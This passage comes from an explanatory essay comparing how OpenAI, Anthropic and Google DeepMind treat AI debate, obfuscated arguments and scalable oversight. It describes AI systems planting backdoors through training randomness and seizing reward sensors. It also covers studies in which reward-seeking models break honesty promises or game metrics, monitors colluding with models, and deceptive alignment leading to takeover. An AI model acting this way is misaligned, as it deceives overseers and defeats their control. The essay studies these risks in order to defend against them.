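| 2⁹⁰ | 57 × 57 = 3,249 | 64 |

The final remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime. The calculation does not use or reveal its divisors, 7 and 13. The method is also fast for large numbers. A 600-digit number needs about 2,000 squarings, which a computer can do almost instantly, even if no computer could find the number's divisors.

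The opponent can therefore win the debate without knowing which range contains a divisor. A debater can prove that an argument has a flaw without locating it, by showing in some other way that the conclusion is false.

The test can miss non-prime numbers. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, yet 2³⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341, just as it would if 341 were prime. Using 3 in place of 2 gives a remainder of 56, which shows that 341 is not prime. A few non-prime numbers, such as 561, pass this simple test far more often. A stronger version, the Miller–Rabin test, misses a non-prime number less than once in a million times after ten random rounds.

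A more serious limit is that most claims have no such test. Fermat's theorem gives a property that every prime must have, and a computer can quickly check whether a number has it. Nobody knows of a comparable property that every safe training method must have, so a false 200-step argument that a method is safe can't be exposed this way. Leike conceded that for some tasks, the AI might have no evidence that it could explain to people.

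If an AI knows that a conclusion is false for a reason people can follow, such as the remainder of 64, they can use that reason and ignore the long argument. Leike thought the harder case was an AI with a reliable "intuition" that it could neither explain nor support. The general problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, is getting an AI to tell people what it knows even when they cannot check its answers.

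Leike's post gives the example of an AI that is excellent at predicting biological processes but poor at explaining them. It might design a drug that works without being able to explain why. People would have to run clinical trials to check the drug's safety, and those trials could miss side effects that take many years to appear. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling would not work well here unless there was enough margin for error to train the AI on real outcomes.

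### Discarding what nobody can check

Leike proposed rejecting the work in cases like these. He imagined an AI writing a program that depends on a certain number being prime, without giving evidence that it is. An AI assistant points out the missing evidence, and the researchers reject the program. They do not need to find a flaw or work out whether the first AI had a correct intuition or was trying to slip in a bug.

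This means they also reject good work. They might have to use a slower program that they can verify, or do the task themselves. Researchers call the extra effort or lost performance that comes with a safer method an alignment tax. Leike thought that even a fairly high tax might be acceptable for an automated alignment researcher, because the system would not have to compete in a market.

Suppose the AI produces 100 research proposals and people can fully check 60 of them. Of the other 40, 30 are sound and 10 rest on false arguments. If people discard all 40, they lose 30 good proposals but keep out every bad one. They can make up much of the loss by running the AI longer to get more proposals. But this will not help if the proposals they most need are always ones they cannot check, which could well be true of methods for aligning a much more capable successor.

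The rule is also harder to apply to an obfuscated argument than to Leike's program, which plainly comes with no evidence. An obfuscated argument contains plenty that looks like evidence, so reviewers would have to reject everything they have not fully checked, even when they have found no fault with it. Leike said that people should discard whatever they cannot "rigorously evaluate", but the same people decide what counts as rigorous, so the rule protects them only if they can tell when their checking is incomplete.

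Formal mathematics avoids this difficulty. Leike suggested that a theorem-proving AI would be a fairly safe and useful assistant for alignment research. A separate program would check every step of its proofs and catch any false step, however long the proof was. People would still have to judge whether the theorem meant what they intended, because a proof that a training method is "safe" is of little use if the formal definition of safety leaves out something important.

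### The flaws a model detects and the flaws it reports

Leike thought researchers could measure how often models detect problems they do not report. Saunders and colleagues had already compared the flaws that models can detect with those they can describe, and Leike calls the difference the discriminator-critique gap in his post. The discriminator is a model trained on answers with known verdicts to judge whether an answer is flawed.

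Suppose a discriminator recognises 80 out of 100 flawed answers, but the model's critiques identify a real flaw in only 70. The gap is 10 answers that the model seems able to recognise as flawed, but whose flaws its critiques don't identify. Leike considered this gap the closest available measure of how well people can access a language model's knowledge. He argued that it would be very hard for a model to hide its knowledge from this measurement, because training the discriminator should pick up any simple pattern in the model's internal activity that helps predict the right verdict.

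If obfuscated arguments were common, they should widen the gap, because a model would recognise a conclusion as false without being able to identify the bad step. In OpenAI's experiment with critiques of summaries, Leike found the gap surprisingly small. His team then struggled to find a clear example of the problem in simple artificial tasks and in a set of programs they had made for the purpose. He took this as a sign that models were "quite good at telling us what's wrong" with their work, but it worried him that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

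This was encouraging evidence about the models of 2022, but it has limited bearing on unlocatable flaws. A small gap can mean that a model describes nearly all the flaws it can detect, or that it can detect very few. A flaw that the model neither detects nor describes does not count towards the gap. Researchers also need to know which answers are flawed to train a discriminator, and for the hardest tasks they will not know. Leike pointed out that AI systems were not yet smarter than people, so nobody had faced the real problem.

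He thought that if models often had knowledge they could not explain, the gap should reveal at least some of it, perhaps in larger models or on harder tasks. Better interpretability tools might also help, and he mentioned early research on reading a model's beliefs directly from its internal activity. Overall, he suspected that the hardest obstacles to alignment would lie elsewhere.

### When the author is trying to deceive

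Leike listed several cases where evaluation is harder than generation. You can write your own signature more easily than someone else can tell whether it is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very difficult to tell from the encrypted file that it contains a dog. He also warned that something designed to mislead people may be much harder for them to evaluate. Even AI systems that play the board game Go better than any person have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit.

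One of his examples comes from alignment research. Training a model involves many random choices, such as its starting values. An AI that secretly controls the source of this randomness can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) without changing anything else in the training process. A human reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss the flaw when reading the training code.

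Discarding unchecked work would not help here, because the reviewer believes the check is complete. An AI assistant might help, because the flaw has a definite location and an assistant that knew about the trick could tell the reviewer to check where the random numbers come from. Debate and assisted evaluation could therefore handle this case in principle, if the assistant knows enough and is honest.

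Leike was less sure about code that people cannot safely run. Programmers usually find out whether a program works by running it, but if they suspect it might break out of its restricted environment, they have to review it first. Leike thought rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. He cited Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can always determine from a program's code how it will behave. If people have to rewrite the AI's code to trust it, the AI has saved them very little work.

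Mowshowitz doubted that running the code would reveal much, since harmful behaviour could lie dormant until some condition was met. He also objected more broadly to Leike's list of examples. If evaluation is easy for 99% of tasks and hard for 1%, he argued, a deceptive AI will attempt its deception in the 1%, and typical research papers or smartphones are weak evidence about those cases.

This is the most damaging criticism of Leike's position because it relies on exceptions he made himself. His defence would be that people choose which work to accept and can refuse the 1%. That works for code they know they cannot run safely, but not for the backdoor or for any obfuscated argument they wrongly believe they have checked.

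### Christiano's view in 2023

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC), joined the same exchange in 2023. He had co-written the original account of obfuscated arguments, and in one respect he took them more seriously than Leike did. He thought that debate and iterated amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and that obfuscated arguments were a large part of the obstacle. He was trying to make that progress himself.

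But he saw little sign that the problem would matter in practice for modestly superhuman systems. Most research on debate and on breaking up questions had run into what he called "more boring practical issues". He did not think obfuscated arguments had had much influence on what other researchers worked on. So he and Leike broadly agreed that the problem was real but not yet urgent.

Christiano and Leike differed more over how to judge an AI's work. Christiano, as quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred to evaluate a proposed action before anyone carried it out. He thought Leike saw a larger role for letting AI systems run experiments and judging the results, but he was not certain.

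Judging results is useful when an argument is too long to check. If an AI gives a false argument for a training method, a trial may show that the method does not work without anyone having to find the faulty step. Christiano worried that a capable AI might get the best results by seizing control of the sensors that measure them, or of the computers that record its reward. Evaluating proposals on paper avoids that incentive, but it prevents people from using much of what the AI knows about the consequences of its actions, and a developer who works this way may fall behind competitors.

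Christiano did not consider either problem serious in 2023. He expected developers to mix the two approaches, and he hoped that OpenAI would test its models well enough to know when the risk of a takeover was becoming significant. He also thought Leike's post was too optimistic in places, because it cited some successes that he would have expected anyway and left out comparable disappointments.

### Christiano's view in 2026

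By late 2026 Christiano was much more worried about time. He had returned to ARC as its head and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The same month, *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported a lecture in which Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

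According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He was talking about alignment methods in general, not debate specifically.

In his post *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. This is compatible with his estimate for superintelligence, which is a harder test than AI that has only just overtaken people. Both estimates also fit his 2023 opinion that the methods might work for modestly superhuman systems but would not scale forever.

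Estimates of how long the modestly superhuman stage might last have changed. Leike's argument depends on a period in which AI can do valuable alignment research and people can still evaluate it. Christiano thinks that once AI can do all AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. In the interview with Patel, he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. A method that only has to work for a while could then have just a few months to be useful.

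Christiano also doubts that AI will be as helpful in those months as Leike hoped. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that AI systems may keep producing conceptual research that looks good in the short term but has little lasting value. People may also struggle to understand an AI's solutions in unfamiliar areas fast enough to trust and use them. This casts doubt on Leike's central assumption that people with AI assistance could evaluate alignment research fairly easily.

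Christiano also describes a failure that goes beyond unlocatable flaws. He expects methods for preventing harmful behaviour to break down once people cannot recognise it even when an AI points it out. Nobody can show the judge the false step in an obfuscated argument, whereas here an assistant does show people the problem, but they cannot tell a real warning from a false alarm. Discarding everything that any assistant objected to might then leave them with almost nothing.

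Christiano's alternative is to look for mathematical explanations of a neural network's behaviour and use them to predict when that behaviour will change. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete.

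## Anthropic's 2025 research recommendations: debate as one item on a list

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from January 2025, lists problems for other people to work on, whereas OpenAI's 2022 and 2023 plans described what OpenAI itself intended to do. Anthropic wrote the list for researchers who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe but were unsure what work AI developers would find useful.

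Members of Anthropic's Alignment Science team described problems they thought were important, and the team sorted them into categories. Anthropic compares the result to a "tasting menu" and says it is not "a list of directions that we are actively working on". The company was doing research in some of these areas, but there were many others where it hoped to see progress and lacked the capacity to invest.

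The list therefore shows that someone on the team thought debate was worth studying in early 2025, but not that Anthropic was using debate or planned to depend on it. Omissions are even weaker evidence, because Anthropic warned that the list was not comprehensive. Anthropic also did not explain how it would combine the methods or which ones would have to work before it released a powerful model, so the list doesn't establish whether debate is a guarantee or one layer in the company's own strategy.

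Anthropic describes safeguards that could help when debate fails. It gives three possible grounds for believing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe: the system lacks the necessary abilities, it is sufficiently aligned, or safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Debate is a way of improving alignment. The safeguards, an approach known as AI control, include having another AI screen a model's inputs and outputs, and they might still prevent a catastrophe after a judge had rewarded a false argument. But Anthropic warns that the screening AI may fail in exactly the cases where the model is acting maliciously, for instance because the two are colluding.

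### Where debate appears

Anthropic lists debate under scalable oversight, in a part on recursive oversight, its term for using AI assistance to turn unreliable oversight into better oversight. One approach is to break hard tasks into subtasks that people can supervise, as iterated amplification does. Another is to set AI systems against each other, in debates or in prover-verifier games like the ones OpenAI tried on grade-school mathematics. Anthropic hopes that "the only equilibrium in these adversarial games" will be one in which the model does its best.

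In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If honest effort is the only equilibrium, training that settles into an equilibrium will produce honest effort. Obfuscated arguments make this less certain. When the judge checks one random step out of 200, as in the earlier example, a lying Alice wins 99.5% of the time and an honest Alice always wins, so honesty has an advantage of only half a percentage point. If the true answer involves unfamiliar ideas and the judge mistakenly rejects 1 in 100 of its sound steps, an honest Alice wins only 99% of the time, and lying becomes the better strategy.

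In Anthropic's more formal description of recursive oversight, developers start with an imperfect reward signal R, such as evaluators' approval. They then use AI assistants, which may themselves have learned from R, to produce a better signal R′, and ideally repeat the process to get R″ and so on. A round of debate can remove errors that some debater is able to point out, but other errors may survive every round.

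### A model that can predict its grader's mistakes

Anthropic considers scalable oversight hardest when the reward signal contains systematic errors that a model is capable enough to exploit. Anthropic uses R for the reward the model receives in training and R* for the reward it would receive if every judgement were correct. For example, R might reflect which answers human raters believe are right, and R* which answers are actually right. Developers have no access to R* on the hardest tasks.

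The difference between R and R* may be harmless if the model cannot predict it. But a model that understands its raters' mistakes can predict the difference, and may then learn to give answers it knows are wrong. Anthropic compares this to a student who is smarter than the teacher and learns to write flawed answers that earn high marks.

For example, suppose a quiz asks for the capitals of 100 countries. In 80 of them the capital is also the largest city, but the grader believes this is true of all 100.

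| Answer | R | R* | R − R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, for France | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Canberra, for Australia | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sydney, for Australia | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that names every capital correctly gets 80 marks from this grader. A model that always names the largest city gets 100, although only 80 of its answers are right. Training on R therefore favours wrong answers, even if the model knows the right ones.

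Anthropic suggests that researchers recreate this situation in a testbed, where they can measure the damage. The testbed has four steps, shown here with the quiz:

1. Researchers start with a correct reward signal and introduce systematic errors. They replace the list of capitals with a list of largest cities.
2. They make sure that the model understands the errors, for instance by explaining them in its instructions.
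3. They train the model on the flawed signal, possibly after applying an oversight technique. Anthropic mentions adding debate to the signal, or training only on cases where the researchers are very confident that it is correct.
4. They grade the trained model against the original, correct signal.

The next table gives invented results for three versions of step 3, assuming that the model learns to collect every available mark and that debate corrects the grader on 15 of the 20 misleading questions.

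| Training signal | Marks in training | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed grader alone | 100 out of 100 | 80 |
| Flawed grader with debate | 100 out of 100 | 95 |
| Only the 80 questions where the grader is reliable | 80 out of 80 | Between 80 and 100 |

Debate helps here because an opponent can tell the grader that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, a fact the grader can easily look up. Training only on the 80 reliable questions has an uncertain result because the model may learn either to name the capital or to name whatever city the grader expects, and those questions reward both habits equally.

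To study obfuscated arguments, researchers would need false answers that an opponent recognises as false but cannot refute. Step 4 would still reveal the damage, because it requires only the correct answers, not the location of any faulty step in the argument. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind have much the same structure. R came from a weak judge and R* from the known answers to the mathematics problems, although the errors were the judge's own rather than planted.

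### Training that teaches models to please the grader

In the testbed, the model is simply told about the grader's mistakes. Whether ordinary training makes a model act on its beliefs about the grader is a separate question. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that ordinary training can do this. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

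The researchers made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences. They put the grader and the leadership in conflict because a model that learned only about the grader might generalize its preferences to everyone else.

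Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

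Beliefs about the grader had a much larger effect late in training. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend when the documents concerned trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied between tests.

They also checked the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. They then applied it to a version of the same model that others had trained to cheat on tests for reward. That version shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

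All of this concerns programming, and the versions of o3 had not been through the safety training that a released model would get. Still, the study shows that a model can come to aim at R itself. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model behaves the same as one that shares its developers' aims, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The 80 reliable quiz questions therefore can't be used to tell the two apart, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help. When the grader is flawed, a model that aims at R will prefer an answer that looks correct to one that is correct.

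Debate can make use of a model that seeks reward. Bob searches for Alice's mistakes because winning earns him a reward, and if the judge is usually right, Alice does best by giving good answers. Problems arise when the judge is wrong, as with a flaw that can't be located, or when there is no judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to keep only Alice's first answer after deployment. An Alice who had learned only how to win would then have no verdict to aim for, and her earlier good answers would be weak evidence of what she would do next. Højmark and colleagues did not test models trained through debate, so their work doesn't show how often such training produces an Alice like this.

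### Help with flaws that nobody can locate

Anthropic's recommendations do not mention obfuscated arguments. The closest passage is about a model that obfuscates its code so that a weaker monitor misses the security holes. Several of the suggested directions could still help with flaws that cannot be located.

One option is to train only where developers are very confident in the reward signal. They would leave out any 200-step argument unless they had checked every step, so Alice would get no reward for an obfuscated one. This resembles Leike's proposal to discard work that people cannot rigorously evaluate, and it likewise depends on people knowing when their checking is incomplete. The model would also get no direct training on the hardest questions.

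Easy-to-hard generalisation is meant to fill that gap. Developers train a model on easy questions with reliable answers and hope that it will behave equally well on hard ones. Anthropic thought this might be especially useful when the signal on hard tasks is systematically wrong, because a model trained on easy tasks would have no incentive to copy the overseers' mistakes. But a debater trained on ten-step arguments, with every step checked, might learn either to defend only what it believes or to defend anything that will survive the judge's checks. Both habits earn the same reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour when an argument has 200 steps and the judge can't check them all. Anthropic invited research on a related trade-off between good labels on unrepresentative tasks and poor labels on representative ones.

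Research on honesty does not require anyone to assess the argument. Anthropic hoped that honest answers might share a recognisable structure, so that researchers could use the model's own knowledge to tell whether it believed its answer. This suits obfuscated arguments well, since both debaters know that the conclusion is false. However, researchers would have to test whether the debater believes the conclusion, not just the individual steps. If one step in 200 is false and the debater doesn't know which, each step is 99.5% likely to be true as far as it can tell, so a detector that examined the steps one by one might find no sign of dishonesty. Researchers monitoring a model's internal activity, another suggestion on the list, would face the same choice between examining the steps and examining the conclusion.

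### Debate in Anthropic's 2023 strategy

Debate had a more definite place in Anthropic's research two years earlier. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) listed "versions of AI-AI debate" among the scalable oversight methods the company was studying. The others included extensions of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model with AI feedback based on written principles. Anthropic thought scaling supervision might be the most promising way to train systems that exceed human abilities and remain safe.

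Anthropic planned to combine supervision with other research, in a portfolio meant to be useful whether safety turned out to be easy, difficult or practically impossible. If its work on oversight and related training methods went well, it expected to produce models that appeared aligned even under very hard tests. Such models might be safe, or they might be behaving well only to pass the tests. Anthropic considered it "merely very difficult" to tell these cases apart with interpretability, which it called a "big, risky bet", but "nearly impossible" with other approaches.

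Anthropic's 2023 strategy treated oversight, including debate, as one layer, because the company wanted a separate check for cases where oversight had only seemed to succeed. That check could in principle catch a model that had won its debates with obfuscated arguments. In 2023 the check was still a research project with early results on small language models, and Anthropic said it was not very attached to any particular plan.

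Researchers at Anthropic also knew about obfuscated arguments. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a debate agenda that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted for Anthropic and New York University. The agenda allows "graceful failures", in which a debate can end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so the judge does not have to accept a flawed 200-step argument merely because nobody has found the error. But a debate over a sound 200-step argument may also end undecided, and the agenda accepts that some questions will be extremely resource-intensive or even impossible to resolve.

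Radhakrishnan tested part of this agenda with versions of Claude 2. Two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read, and a program checked their quotations against the text. Neither debater saw the other's argument. As Radhakrishnan trained the debaters and the judge together, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The judge always had to choose one of two answers, so the experiment did not test graceful failures.

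Bowman gave a talk that December titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He described debate between AI systems, with a human moderator, as his and his collaborators' main agenda for helping people supervise AI on subjects they do not fully understand.

### Bowman's and Hubinger's priorities

Nine months later Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, set out in *The Checklist* (2024) what he thought a company like Anthropic would have to achieve. It does not mention debate by name. Bowman stressed that nothing in it was a firm commitment by the company and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

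Bowman expected a period in which AI could do any job a person can do remotely, including AI research, without yet being dramatically superhuman. He saw scalable oversight as the "central pillar" of aligning these systems. He thought developers could tolerate some risk of misalignment at this stage, because they would not trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. He also wanted monitoring and other external safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if a model tried to cause it.

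Oversight is one of several safeguards during that period, but there is less room for error afterwards. Bowman wrote that before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers must have "fully, perfectly" solved the core challenges of alignment, or some related problem whose solution would rule out a catastrophic loss of control. He expected them to rely largely on automated researchers to do this, and he doubted that a company could recover from major errors after that point. If the automated researchers produced an obfuscated argument for a new alignment method and people accepted it, the earlier safeguards might not be enough to contain the result.

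Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, adapted his November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document for colleagues. He argued that people could still understand what current models were doing by reading their outputs, and so had not yet faced the hard version of the oversight problem, in which a model's work is too complex and its faults too subtle for people to establish the truth. He therefore wanted oversight methods that could improve without correct answers to learn from.

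Scalable oversight is one of nine directions in the essay, and Hubinger does not mention debate. He lists interpretability first. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the deception. Such evidence is useful when an argument has a flaw that no one can locate, because it does not depend on following the argument. Hubinger describes control as a second layer of defence that could keep a misaligned model useful for alignment research for a while. He favours automating that research but does not want to leave the hard problems until it is automated, partly because developers have to align the automated researcher first and might run out of time.

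### Anthropic's plans and research in 2026

Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, described Anthropic's oversight research in *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 post on his own blog. The researchers had spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is difficult to measure, and had not made much progress. Leike did not know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve.

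Leike aimed for an automated alignment researcher, as he had at OpenAI. He expected that people could read and understand its work while it was roughly as capable as they were. He also thought researchers could measure progress in many areas of alignment without a general solution to fuzzy tasks. He did not name debate as part of the solution.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test on a measurable problem of this kind. Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, the problem OpenAI had studied in 2023. They closed 97% of the performance gap in the main test, compared with 23% for two human researchers. Their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The method closest to debate was one used for comparison, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in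 the technical report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. It trains the strong model to write critiques that help its weak teacher, but no opponent answers them.

The experiment also produced a small example of R and R* diverging. The copies of Claude were scored on closing the gap, while Anthropic wanted to learn how a strong model can benefit from a weak teacher. One copy found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it had the strong model choose that answer without using the teacher. The researchers caught such tricks and disqualified the entries. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and that AI systems might eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. In an August follow-up, Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, though Anthropic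 cautioned that the tests were only proxies for real-world misalignment.

The titles and summaries on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* from February 2025 to July 2026 also don't mention debate. Many of those publications are about monitoring, honesty or audits for hidden misbehaviour in models. The company may have continued its debate research without publishing it.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists some of the company's highest-priority safety goals, does not mention debate either. The October 2026 version describes automated tests of whether models follow Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, along with evidence from interpretability. By January 2027 Anthropic wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for problems, including concerning behaviour by its own models. Such a search might catch a harmful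 action that followed from a false argument, even if nobody had noticed the error.

Anthropic said in an update that its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as early as 2027. In the same update, however, it retired the current form of its main alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective. It had tried reviewing a sample of its training data and rewards, but stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. There may have been little to find, or all the checks may have missed the same problems.

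## Google DeepMind's 2025 approach: debate as the main bet within the first line of defence

Google DeepMind gives debate a more definite role than OpenAI or Anthropic does. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues set out how the company hopes to stop advanced AI from seriously harming humanity. They discussed several methods for overseeing AI systems more capable than people and wrote that "we plan to focus our work most heavily on debate". They expected their training methods to fail in some cases, and they planned further safeguards for a model that is misaligned despite the training.

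The document is a research agenda, and researchers have yet to develop many of its safeguards. It deals mainly with misuse, in which a person tells an AI to do something harmful, and misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not want. Debate belongs to the work on misalignment. As one example of misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe an AI whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it knows they are wrong. An AI that wins debates with obfuscated arguments would fit this description, since it knows that its conclusion is false.

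When an AI believes a false argument, Shah and colleagues call this a mistake. Debate might not expose it, because the opponent is a copy of the same model and may share the belief. They left mistakes out of the plan because they expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to prevent most severe harm from them. They noted exceptions, such as an AI that develops a dangerous technology in its research without realising the danger.

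### The two lines of defence

The first line of defence is training, which should produce a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. The second is monitoring and security, which should prevent severe harm if training fails.

Shah and colleagues describe an AI that writes code and earns rewards according to how many of its changes go into use. Human reviewers miss subtle faults, so the AI learns to cut corners where they are unlikely to notice. Applied to this case, Google DeepMind's approach has four parts:

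1. Amplified oversight improves the reviewers' verdicts. A second AI points out faults that they would have missed, for instance in a debate.
2. Training uses those verdicts to change the model's behaviour.
3. Robust training looks for unusual situations in which the model might still behave badly, and trains it on those too.
4. Monitoring and security limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.

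Samuel Albanie, a co-author, said in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), another episode of AXRP, that good verdicts will probably be "extraordinarily expensive". The company therefore also studies how a model can learn more from each verdict. A comparison between two answers gives a model at most one bit of information, so a judge might follow a debate for an hour and the model would learn only which answer won. Written criticism, or separate feedback on each step of a long task, would teach it more.

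Shah and colleagues thought that amplified oversight and robust training could be enough in principle, but that "in practice there will remain some holes". They therefore wanted to treat the model like an employee who might turn against their employer. For example, an AI that writes code might be allowed to read the internet but write only to a few approved sites. In June 2026 Google DeepMind published a fuller plan for containing AI agents that may be misaligned, as Kahn reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI agents* (2026).

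When the danger comes from something the AI does itself, debate is one layer of defence among several, because access restrictions apply regardless of what the judge decides. Restrictions offer much less protection when people act on the AI's advice. If a judge wrongly approves an unsafe training method, the company's own researchers will apply it, so the AI needs no special access to cause harm.

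### Flawed rewards and unintended goals

Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources. In specification gaming, the reward favours bad behaviour, as when reviewers accept faulty code. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. Amplified oversight, including debate, addresses only specification gaming.

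Even if debates expose every fault in the coding AI's work, so that only good code earns a reward, the AI may have learned either to write good code or to get its changes into use by any means. Both goals lead to the same behaviour during training, but to different behaviour once the AI has enough access to plant a vulnerability that lets it skip review. No one could have told from the verdicts which goal it had, even if every verdict was correct, just as no one could tell from the reliable questions in the quiz about capitals what a model had learned.

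Google DeepMind's answer to this problem is robust training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. But developers may be unable to produce some of these inputs. Shah and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a very large number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but developers who cannot factor the number cannot create the input. They might instead alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors, and train it in that state. The alteration must not also make the model believe that its developers want the harmful action, or the training would teach it the wrong lesson.

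Google DeepMind was most worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pursues a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. The company said this requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and more capable models that can plan. Debate could help prevent deceptive alignment by removing specification gaming, which the company considered very common and hard to avoid, but it does nothing about the other two. The company was least sure whether models would acquire harmful long-term goals, and rated this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, depending on how models generalise and where people use them.

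### Why Google DeepMind chose debate

Shah and colleagues present debate as a next step when simpler kinds of feedback stop working. People can demonstrate a task, and when demonstrations become too difficult or costly, they can rate an AI's attempts. When rating becomes hard, an AI can help the raters by writing critiques, as OpenAI's models did for summaries and code. But a rater may not be able to tell whether a critique is right. Another AI can then criticise the critique, and if the exchange continues, it becomes a debate.

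Google DeepMind gave two reasons for concentrating on debate. First, the theory of debate lets researchers study parts of the oversight problem before superhuman AI exists, such as whether an honest debater could beat a dishonest one with far more computing power. Second, researchers can run debate experiments with language models, although debate has helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

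Weak-to-strong generalisation, which OpenAI had tested in 2023, leaves the supervisor's flawed verdicts as they are. Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about improving those verdicts than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. They saw no good theory of how to train a model so that it would be sure to generalise as its developers wanted. With debate, researchers can at least state that success requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie.

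A model trained with debate must still generalise well, because it will face situations that no debate covered. Debate makes this easier in one respect, because the model has to extend good verdicts to new cases, whereas weak-to-strong generalisation also requires it to disregard bad verdicts.

In a forum discussion after the paper's release, a critic objected that amplified oversight seemed to assume alignment, because the debaters would have to want the truth. A co-author replied that the rules of the game should make honesty win whatever the debaters want. The theorems assume that the debaters are capable enough but assume nothing about their goals. The co-author acknowledged, however, that the theorems often show only that honesty is a winning strategy, not that it is the only one. Anthropic had expressed hope in its recommendations for the stronger result, in which honest effort is the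 only equilibrium. Actual training may also settle on behaviour that the theorems do not describe.

The critic's point is stronger when applied to the judge. The co-author agreed that the judge has to aim for the truth and thought this a reasonable assumption. The critic accepted that assumption for human judges but not for AI ones, which Google DeepMind also plans to use.

### Obfuscated arguments and reasons beyond words

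Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic plans, Google DeepMind's plan discusses obfuscated arguments directly. Shah and colleagues describe the problem much as Barnes and Christiano did, with an opponent who can only guess which sub-claim is false. They call the search for rules that would prevent this an active area of research. They also say that debate cannot achieve the goal of amplified oversight if an honest debater cannot efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith.

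That goal requires feedback that takes account of all the AI's reasons for an output. Shah and colleagues include among these reasons facts that the AI cannot put into words but that researchers could predict from its internal activity. In an obfuscated argument, Alice knows that her conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. A judge who knew everything she knew would reject the conclusion without being able to find that step either, so approving the argument is a failure by Google DeepMind's own standard. A method that revealed Alice's disbelief would meet the standard on this point, even if the faulty step could not be found.

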